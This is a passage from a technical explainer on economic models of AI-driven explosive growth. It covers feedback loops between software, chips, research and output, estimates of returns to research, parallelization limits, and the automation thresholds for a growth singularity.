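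The spillovers alone have an eigenvalue of 0.89, and the economic loop alone has one of 0.5. Together they give 1.34, well past the threshold. Because both fields also feed into output, a gain in software can now lead to further gains in software through a combination of spillovers and output. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips raise output, which pays for more software research.

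The economic loop lowers the spillovers needed for an explosion from about 0.45 to 0.24, as the table shows.

| Each spillover | Spillovers alone | Economic loop alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.34 |

Below the threshold, the loops also strengthen each other. Suppose the number of researchers in each field grows by 1% a year while the production workforce stays constant. With only spillovers of 0.2, long-run growth is 2.5% a year for software and 7.5% for chips, as before. With only the economic loop, it is 2% and 10%. With both, it is 15% and 45%, and capital grows by 50% a year on the balanced growth path.

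One-way spillovers could not contribute to an explosion in the previous section, but they matter once output pays for research. Suppose software helps chip research with a spillover of 0.4, but chips do not directly help software research. The spillover matrix then has an eigenvalue of 0. Adding it to the economic matrix still raises the combined eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.73, because progress in chips now helps software through output. A field that helps many others but receives little help in return can therefore strengthen the feedback, as long as the fields it helps contribute to output.

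The example exaggerates the economic loop by giving software and chips all the weight in output. If each had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and progress elsewhere did not respond, the combined eigenvalue would be 0.94. With spillovers of 0.4, the two fields need a combined weight of about 0.24 to cross the threshold. Progress in computing has to become useful across a large part of the economy before the money it earns can contribute much to the loop.

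The previous section's warning about old estimates of β also applies to the economic loop, because equipment contributed to the progress that economists observed. An eigenvalue of 1.34 could therefore describe only a future in which β is unchanged but spillovers are stronger or capital matters more to research.

Construction time also limits the loop. A chip factory takes years to build, and Ord's result about minimum completion times rules out a singularity in any loop that requires building new factories.

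### Data that production leaves behind

Output can also improve technology without research. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy that learns from data it generates while producing goods. For example, a company that runs self-driving cars records every journey and can train its next system on the recordings. The model has no scientists, but it has the same two loops, one through capital and the other through knowledge.

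In their model, output comes from many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Machines become more productive at a task as data about it accumulate, in proportion to D^η, where D is the stock of data and η is between 0 and 1, so returns to data diminish. With η at 0.5, four times as much data makes a machine twice as productive. Firms give a task to machines once that is cheaper than paying people, so more data improves machines on the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones.

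Farboodi and colleagues first hold the capital stock fixed. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines still end up doing almost all of them, but only after a very long time. In the simplest version, where all tasks are alike and η is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people eventually halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If people still did 10% of tasks after 20 years, they would do 5% after 40 years and 2.5% after 80.

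The slowness follows from the data loop itself. Once machines do nearly all the work, output is about D^η · K, and output adds to the stock of data, so

dD/dt = D^η · K

With K fixed and η below 1, data grow without limit but at a falling percentage rate, as in a single research field with β above 0. Capital accumulation without new data does not accelerate either. At best, when machines do every task, it gives the steady growth of the AK model.

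When Farboodi and colleagues let people save and invest, the two processes together produce a singularity. The proof is simple because each unit of output adds to both stocks. Once data are plentiful enough to make depreciation small compared with investment, capital rises by at least a fixed fraction of every addition to data. K is then at least proportional to D, and replacing K in the data equation gives

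dD/dt ≥ ω · D^(1+η)

where ω is a positive constant. The exponent is above 1 for any positive η, so growth explodes however steep the diminishing returns to data are. The proof needs the saving rate to stay above some positive floor, and Farboodi and colleagues show that households can choose such a path.

There is no threshold for η because full automation has already raised the capital loop's gain to 1. Any improvement in machines that responds to output then makes growth explosive. The corresponding case in Aghion and colleagues' formula is α approaching 1, where 1−α goes to zero and the loop gain becomes arbitrarily large, however small γ is.

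The size of η strongly affects when the singularity arrives. If data and capital grow in proportion and depreciation is negligible, the growth rate of data rises in proportion to D^η. If that rate starts at 5% a year, the singularity arrives after 40 years when η is 0.5 and after 200 years when η is 0.1.

Farboodi and colleagues describe their case as pessimistic in some respects, since they let tasks be strong complements and rule out transfer of data between them. But they also make assumptions that favor explosive growth, namely that data never go out of date and that more data always make machines more productive, without limit. They base the power law on experiments with large language models, whose prediction errors fall roughly as a power of the amount of training data. To link errors to economic output, they assume that a machine's productivity is inversely related to its error rate,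 which they call a "substantial" assumption.

The list of tasks is also fixed. If new kinds of work kept appearing, machines would have little data about them at first, and people would keep a temporary advantage. Farboodi and colleagues leave that case to future work, but suggest that the outcome would depend on how quickly new tasks appear compared with how well data from old tasks carry over to them.

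## How does automation strengthen the loops or create new ones?

The loops are weak while people do most of the work, because extra output pays for machines but doesn't produce extra workers or scientists. If AI takes over some of their tasks, those tasks depend on chips and software, which investment and research can increase.

### Work as a bundle of tasks

The task model treats work as a bundle of tasks, each done by people or machines. Zeira applied it to production, and Aghion and colleagues extended it to research. They note that machines already do many tasks in economists' research, such as ordering supplies, analysing data and solving mathematical problems.

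Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each. AI then takes over two of the tasks and does as much on each as ten people did. The 100 researchers spread out over the other eight tasks, 12.5 to each, and the laboratory gets about 20% more work done.

That gain comes only once. The lasting change is in how the laboratory can grow afterwards. If one task can make up for another in the Cobb-Douglas way, the amount of work done is

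work = N^f · L^(1−f)

where N is AI labour, L is human labour and f is the automated share. The equation omits a constant multiplier. In the example f is 0.2. Before automation, the laboratory could do more only by hiring people, and doubling its staff doubled its work. Now doubling the staff adds 74%, and doubling AI labour adds 15% with no new staff at all. Automation has moved a fifth of the weight from an input that output can't increase to one that it can.

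In goods production, ordinary capital has an exponent of α, and the tasks that people did before automation have an exponent of 1−α. If AI does a share f_Y of those tasks, the combined exponent on accumulable factors rises from α to α + f_Y · (1−α). With α = 0.4, automating half of the tasks raises it from 0.4 to 0.7.

### AI labour as hardware times software

AI labour is the quantity of computing hardware multiplied by the level of software:

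N = Q · S

Q measures how many computations the hardware can do in a given time, and S measures how much work AI does per computation. If a data centre runs 1,000 AI workers, software that halves the computation each worker needs lets it run 2,000. Doubling the hardware has the same effect, and doing both lets it run 4,000.

The quantity of hardware depends in turn on how much money people spend on chips and how much computation each dollar buys. Bigger chip budgets, better chips and better software can therefore all increase AI labour. Output funds the budgets, and research improves the chips and software.

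Counting software as extra workers is a major simplification. Ord objects that this model describes a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion, since the AI workers multiply without becoming smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on raising its own intelligence and would presumably do so where that was more productive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates the two kinds of progress. Better software can reduce the computation needed to run a system of a given ability, or the computation needed to train one, so that the same chips can train a more capable system.

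### One trip around a four-part economy

Davidson and colleagues divide the economy into final output and three kinds of research: on software, on chips and on everything else, which they call general research. AI does a different share of the work in each part: f_Y in producing output, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research and f_A in general research. Output is

Y = A · K^α · (N^(f_Y) · L^(1−f_Y))^(1−α)

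and software improves according to

new software ideas per year = (N^(f_S) · R_S^(1−f_S))^λ · S^(1−β_S)

where R_S is the number of human software researchers. Chip quality H and general technology A follow the same law as software, each with its own automated share and its own β. Each part of the economy uses a constant fraction of all AI labour.

To find the loop gain, suppose that AI labour rises by 1% and follow the effects through each part until they settle:

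1. In production, 1% more AI labour does f_Y% more work. Output rises by (1−α) · f_Y% at first, and by f_Y% once ordinary capital has caught up. A constant share of output goes to chips, so hardware also rises by f_Y%.
2. Software research effort rises by f_S%. In the long run software improves by r_S times as much, or f_S · r_S%.
3. Chips improve by f_H · r_H% for the same reason, and the same budget buys that much more computing power.
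4. General technology improves by f_A · r_A%. This raises output by f_A · r_A/(1−α)% once capital has caught up, and the economy buys that much more hardware.

Since AI labour is a product of hardware and software, the percentages add up. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α) > 1

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This threshold depends only on the labour share, the returns to research and the automated shares.

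Davidson and colleagues give γ different meanings in different equations. Here, as earlier, it is the exponent on capital in research. The four-part economy leaves out laboratories and other research equipment, so γ is 0. A higher γ would make the loops stronger.

### Which loops are technological and which are economic

The software term is purely technological. Better software makes AI a more productive software researcher, which improves software further without extra spending. The chip term is also technological, because it works even if output and chip budgets stay the same. But it depends on chip spending, since a better design adds no AI labour until someone manufactures the chips and installs them in place of older ones.

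The production term describes a purely economic loop that operates even without new ideas. AI workers produce goods, and people trade some of those goods for more chips, which run more AI workers. This is the capital loop of the Solow model with much of the human bottleneck removed.

In this model, a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel does nothing directly for AI software or chips, but it raises output, and the extra output buys hardware. The term for general research is therefore zero if AI makes no discoveries or the economy doesn't spend its gains on chips.

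The table gives each part's gain when AI does 10% of the work in every part, and the gain if AI did all the work in one part and none elsewhere. It assumes a capital exponent of 0.4 and returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. The next section examines the evidence for such numbers.

| Part of the economy | Kind of loop | Gain at 10% automation | Gain if AI does all the work in this part only |
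|---|---|---|---|
| Production | economic | 0.10 | 1 |
| Software research | technological | 0.10 | 1 |
| Chip research | technological | 0.50 | 5 |
| General research | both | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| All four together | | 0.75 | |

With a total gain of 0.75, a 1% rise in AI labour eventually becomes a rise of about 4%. Growth is much faster than it would be without automation, but it isn't explosive.

Automated production also makes it easier for research to reach the threshold. If AI does half of the work in production, the three research terms have to add up to only 0.5.

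Cunningham and colleagues draw the economy as a diagram in which arrows connect inputs to outputs, and each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of loops that return to the same quantity add up. In the general-research loop, for example, the product is f_A · r_A · 1/(1−α). The method also works for other models.

In the four-term condition, extra hardware only runs more AI workers, but in their model it also trains more capable systems and lets researchers run more experiments. This creates an economic loop that needs no progress in algorithms. More capable AI raises output, output pays for more training, and training makes AI more capable. If a 1% increase in capability raised output by 1.5%, and 1% more computing power for training raised capability by 0.4%, this loop would have a gain of 0.6 by itself.

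Cunningham and colleagues add that "output" in such a loop could equally be the revenue of one AI company. As its models improve, the company earns more and can buy more chips and data. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Since a single company buys too few chips to change their price much, its loop can speed up AI progress long before anyone could detect an effect on GDP.

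### Spillovers between fields that had none

A tool like AlphaChip, which arranges the blocks of a chip for human researchers, helps only the field it was made for. Once AI does research itself, any general improvement in AI software helps every field in which AI does some of the work.

Suppose better AI software has never helped battery research, so the spillover ϕ from software to batteries is 0. AI then takes over 20% of the research tasks. With λ = 1, the number of new battery ideas per year now depends on N^0.2. Because N includes the level of software S, it also depends on S^0.2. The spillover has risen to 0.2, so doubling S produces about 15% more battery ideas a year, even if no software researcher works on batteries.

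In general, software has a spillover of λ · f into a field in which AI does a share f of the work. Better chips have the same spillover once they have replaced the old ones. Dividing by the receiving field's β gives f · r, the entry in the spillover matrix. With 10% automation and the returns used above, the matrix for software and chips is

| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
| Into software | 0.1 | 0.1 |
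| Into chips | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns are identical because 1% more AI labour helps a researcher equally whether it comes from software or hardware. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, here 0.6, which equals the sum of the software and chip terms in the explosion condition. The full condition is also a sum because every loop in the four-part economy passes through AI labour.

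The diagonal is no longer zero, as it was when fields only made tools for each other, because software now helps its own research through AI labour. This effect adds to whatever software's β already includes, and is equivalent to lowering that β by λ · f_S. Ord shows that when AI does all the software research, the exponent on S in the law of idea production rises from 1−β to 1+λ−β. He notes that Ray Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades earlier when modelling computers that speed up their own development.

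These spillovers also avoid some of the double counting described earlier. Economists estimated most values of β from periods when AI did almost no research, so those estimates can't include the help that AI researchers will give. Some double counting can remain for AI software. If AI was already writing part of the code during the years the data cover, the measured β includes some of its contribution.

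Better batteries help software only by raising output, which is why the general-research term passes through the economy. But a one-way spillover is enough to spread an explosion that starts elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks until it reaches a singularity. Any positive spillover from cognitive ability to research on physical tasks then makes physical productivity explode too. They doubt that this would happen in reality, because natural laws may limit how productive some physical processes can become, regardless of cognitive ability.

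### Automating one part at a time

If AI does all the work in production and none of the research, the gain is exactly 1. This is the AK economy again, with AI workers in place of robots. It grows exponentially while technology is fixed, and its growth becomes a Type I explosion if human scientists keep improving technology.

Such an economy is already at the threshold, so automating even a little research would put it above. If AI also did 1% of software research, the gain would be 1.01 and the equations would have a singularity, though probably a distant one.

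If AI does all general research and nothing else, the gain is 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53. Apart from rounding, this matches the previous section's figure for an economy in which machines do all the research, because chips here play the same role as research equipment did there. Replacing every scientist outside computing with AI would roughly double the eventual effect of a rise in AI labour, and then the loop would fade. The gain would reach 1 only if AI also did about 47% of the work in production.

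Trammell and Korinek surveyed many models and reached the same ranking. They find that automating production alone would robustly bring a dramatic rise in growth, whereas automating research alone might not. In the four-part economy, this is because fully automated production avoids diminishing returns, while general research, with an r of 0.32, does not.

With automated software research alone, the gain is r_S, so growth in software accelerates only if r_S exceeds 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* derives this condition for a fixed amount of hardware. The acceleration could be gradual. The paper calculates that when λ exceeds β by 0.39, software has to double about 8.5 times, a more than 300-fold improvement, before its growth rate is ten times as high as at the start. The number of doublings would be the same whether the first took a year or a month.

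A software explosion may not raise output much in the rest of the economy. In the equation for output, AI labour has a long-run exponent of f_Y, the share of production work that AI does. If AI does 10% of the work in production and none in general research, multiplying AI labour by 1,000 only doubles output in the long run. If it does none of the work in either, output doesn't rise.

### What the condition assumes

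The condition treats the automated shares as fixed, so it describes where the economy would go if automation stopped at a given level. But the shares can change while the loops are running. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Such an economy could start below the threshold and cross it as automation increases.

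The automated share of tasks could also fall. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) model an economy in which automation takes tasks away from people while researchers create new versions of existing tasks that people do better than machines. If the two processes keep pace, the automated share stays the same however many tasks machines take over. Aghion and colleagues suggest this as one reason why two centuries of automation have not steadily raised capital's share of income.

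Davidson and colleagues also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), so enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. A later section drops this assumption.

Another simplification is to assume that a single level of software determines how productive AI is at every task. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly elsewhere for lack of suitable data. The software loop would then accelerate without a matching rise in AI labour for production or general research. The software loop could also stall. If a program that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

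The model holds constant the fraction of output people save and how they divide AI labour and chip budgets among uses. If a company moved more of its AI labour from serving customers to research, progress would speed up for a while. But the share used for research can't exceed 100%, so the shift doesn't alter the threshold.

People who expect to be enormously rich have less reason to save, and a falling saving rate could weaken the economic loop. Trammell and Korinek show that in an economy where machines can do all the work and keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. Each better generation of machines raises the return on investment, so a dollar saved today buys a rapidly growing amount of future consumption. Saving could fall fast enough only if people's unwillingness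 to postpone consumption grew without limit as they got richer.

The assumption of a steady research effort is harder to defend if some research still depends on people. Aghion and colleagues model innovations that each require two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. Each innovation displaces the one before it, so the faster machines complete their step, the sooner a rival replaces any new product and the less its inventor earns. In the limit, with no time between innovations, the private reward for human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. Firms would therefore cut research when, according to the model with a constant research share, it should pay off most.

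## How quickly do returns to research diminish?

The loop gains in the previous section depend on r, the returns to research. The examples used an r of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. Small errors in the software value matter a great deal, because if AI did all the software research on a fixed stock of hardware, progress would speed up with an r of 1.1 and slow down with an r of 0.9.

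### Dividing one growth rate by another

As in Jones's model, λ · g_R = β · g_A on a balanced growth path, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

An economist can therefore estimate r from only the growth rate of a technology and the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Chip technology has improved by about 37% a year while research effort on chips has grown by about 7.4% a year, so r is 37/7.4, or 5. At those rates, compounded continuously, chip technology doubles every 1.9 years and research effort every 9.4 years, so technology doubles five times each time effort doubles. If λ is 1, β is 0.2.

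That β for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates a β of 3.1, again with λ set to 1, which gives an r of about 0.32. It measures technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. It measures research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which approximates the number of researchers the money could hire. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates from the same data that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%. The ratio of these growth rates is 0.27, close to the 0.32 from the earlier paper.

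The ratio does not determine λ and β separately, but the pace of an acceleration depends on both. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, or from a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.4. If AI did all the software research, the growth rate of software would rise in proportion to S^(λ−β). Growth would be ten times as fast after about 17 doublings of software in the first case and about 33 in the second.

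### Did the research cause the progress?

Dividing the two growth rates gives an estimate even if the measured research had nothing to do with the measured progress. To check for a connection, Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to the law of idea production and found the λ and β that best fit the 66 yearly changes in US productivity. They got a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, which give an r of 0.245. But the standard errors are 0.82 and 2.51, so neither λ nor β is estimated precisely.

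The cause is that productivity and research effort both rose very steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series grow at constant rates, any λ and β in the right ratio fit about equally well. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 observations carry only about as much information about the separate values as three independent observations would. They could not reject a λ of 0, at which researchers have no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The estimate of 0.32 therefore depends on the belief that research raises productivity, which is reasonable but has to come from outside this dataset.

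Choosing the right measure of research effort is hard in any field. Bloom and co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, for which good data exist, but light became cheaper through advances including better electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They could not work out whose research to count, so they left light out.

Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2023 that people who join a growing research workforce may be less productive than those already there. If so, effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and r is higher than it looks. If the average US researcher's ability had fallen by 1% a year, effective effort would have grown by about 4.15% a year instead of 5.15%, and the ratio would be 0.34 instead of 0.27. Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability, because all the copies would be equally able. Estimates from human researchers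 may therefore understate the returns to AI researchers, although identical copies may also duplicate each other's work more often.

### Estimates for software

Computer chess offers unusually detailed data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured its technology by its efficiency, meaning how much less computation newer versions need to play as well as older ones. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates gives an r of 2.4.

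The full fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which implies an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Unlike in the US productivity data, the link between effort and progress is statistically significant. The two estimates of r differ because Stockfish was not on a balanced path. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the program was improving much faster than it could in the long run. The simple ratio is accurate only if that speed is permanent, so it wrongly put r above 1.

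Other kinds of software have much thinner records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject:

| Kind of software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
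| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A field can progress slowly and still have high returns to research. Efficiency in linear programming took more than six years to double, yet the field's r may be above 1 because few people joined it. With so little data, the results also depend partly on the starting assumptions, under which r was equally likely to be above or below 1.

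Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.8, with the highest for language models. They consider paper counts a flawed measure of effort. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. Counting every computer vision paper as well would add a great deal of research that did nothing for language models.

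Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single company, OpenAI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing takes two-thirds of the research budget, which implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. The logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of effort growth is about 0.96.

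That figure leaves out academic researchers, whose discoveries AI companies use. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would raise the estimate of r. If total effort had grown 2.5-fold a year, r would be 1.2. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, although progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

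An even larger problem is that companies' computing power grew along with their staff, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from experiments run on the extra chips. Automating research would add researchers but not chips. If computing has an exponent of two-thirds in research effort, researchers have an exponent of only one-third, and every estimate of r has to be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.8 down to 0.4 to 0.6. Computing may be even harder to replace than this calculation assumes, as a later section discusses.

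Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in a 2025 report for Forethought that if AI automated all AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns to software research. Davidson and colleagues use estimates of these returns in their model of a four-part economy, but they have no independent measure of how fast the number of software researchers has grown. They infer that growth rate from r, so it can't be used to check r.

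### How many researchers can work at once?

All these estimates come from periods in which research effort grew gradually. If AI systems could do research, the number of researchers might multiply a thousandfold in a few years, and the parallelization penalty would matter much more. With the λ of 0.39 estimated for Stockfish, doubling the number of tests produces 31% more improvements, and a thousandfold increase produces about 15 times as many. In the standard model, λ stays the same however many researchers there are, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time.

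Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Suppose engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, so no number of engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. The same applies to AI research, where many experiments can start only once earlier ones have finished. A million AI researchers would also have to share their results, avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find.

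Trammell proposes that the amount of useful research effort is limited by what he calls parallelization technology. This includes anything that lets more researchers work productively at the same time, such as a simulator on which engineers can test many factory layouts at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that parallelization technology can absorb. In the past, the effort available was usually smaller, so historical data provide little evidence about where the limit is.

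Suppose that AI does all the software research on fixed hardware and that r is 1.5. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, and if all of them were useful, it would lead to another 1.5 doublings. The outcome now also depends on how much the ceiling rises each time software doubles:

| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of software | Further doublings of software | Outcome |
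|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.5 | Explosive growth |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | Slower explosive growth |
| 0.67 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Growth fades |

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in software alone, but no longer sufficient. Trammell's argument is less restrictive than Ord's proof about minimum completion times, because it allows better tools to shorten each step without limit.

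AI researchers could be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together, after which the ceiling could limit them again. AI systems might also become better researchers, which the ceiling would not prevent. At present, though, copies of one system tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

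Hardly anyone has measured the point at which adding more researchers in parallel stops helping. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents stop helping. One possible problem is speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run a related test. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first improvements to NanoGPT cheaply, but that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. But the agents' results come from a single run, and they don't show whether progress slowed because of a limit on parallel work or because easy improvements ran short.

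### The loop inside AI research

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the software loop as it operates now, while people still do much of the research. In their diagram, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or hardware if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

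return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research, r, is measured as before. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year too, which suggests that r is about 1.

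Capability here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training computation is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

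They estimate that the actual response is about 9% per point. The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that writes software. They assume that AI did not yet speed up research, since the studies then available were inconclusive and an influential one found that AI slowed programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point.

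In the terms used earlier, the loop gain is about 0.56. For the loop to sustain itself, the 16 points would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do, because it depends on computing power as well as labour. If labour has an exponent of one-third in research effort, quadrupling labour productivity raises effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

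Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the response to rise, and see signs that it already has. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced models of little use to them. An average over 16 points does not show such changes. If the first eight points had made engineers 1.5 times as productive, the last eight would account for a further 2.7-fold gain, or about 12% per point.

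Evidence from AI companies supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its AI models' decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

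The last figure matters because the response of effort to capability should depend on how much of the research budget goes to running AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their budgets efficiently, the response equals that share multiplied by the percentage increase in AI workers that one capability point is worth. Estimates based on research from 2023 imply that a point is worth 15% to 30% more workers. For the response to reach 15%, AI labour would have to take about half of all research spending if a point is worth 30%, and nearly all of it if a point is worth 15%. Companies do not publish the share, so it could still be small after a 100-fold increase.

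The 15% threshold is no more certain than the estimate of r. Estimates of the growth of algorithmic efficiency vary widely, especially when they include improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from large amounts of text. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year. The percentages are logarithmic, like the 15%.

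| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, a response of 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold over the period that estimate covers, since companies have begun to run large numbers of AI agents. If effort had also grown tenfold, r would again be 1 and the threshold would be 15%.

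Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms help most when a company also trains on more computing power. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would therefore improve models by less than past data suggest. Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible explanation that is less discouraging for the feedback loop. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might find different ones if they had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

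### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a result more favourable to an explosion by asking whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if automation kept advancing as it has recently, with the number of people and chips held constant. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop sustains itself at today's level of automation.

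In this model, better AI software helps research by increasing efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Neither can replace the other, because more efficient AI doesn't help with tasks that only people can do, and AI that could do more tasks without becoming more efficient would have to spread the same computing power across all of them. Each therefore has its own return, and software progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns exceed 1.

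The efficiency return is the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, and Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with data on how long research tasks take people to estimate a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

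When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges of all the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These odds apply only within the model, which leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The model also assumes that the share of tasks reserved for people keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to software progress, although the last few tasks might be much harder to automate. Its outcome depends mainly on how fast AI software becomes more efficient, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

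## How much automation would cross the threshold, and how soon?

With returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and a labour share of 0.6, growth in the four-part economy explodes if

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does in software research, chip research, general research and production. The 0.53 is 0.32 divided by the labour share.

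### The thresholds

If AI does the same share f of the work in all four parts, the left side adds up to 7.53f, so growth explodes once f exceeds 1/7.53, or about 13%. The same division gives the threshold for any other combination of parts.

| Parts in which AI does an equal share of the work | Gain if AI did all of that work | Share at which the gain reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.53 | 13% |
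| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
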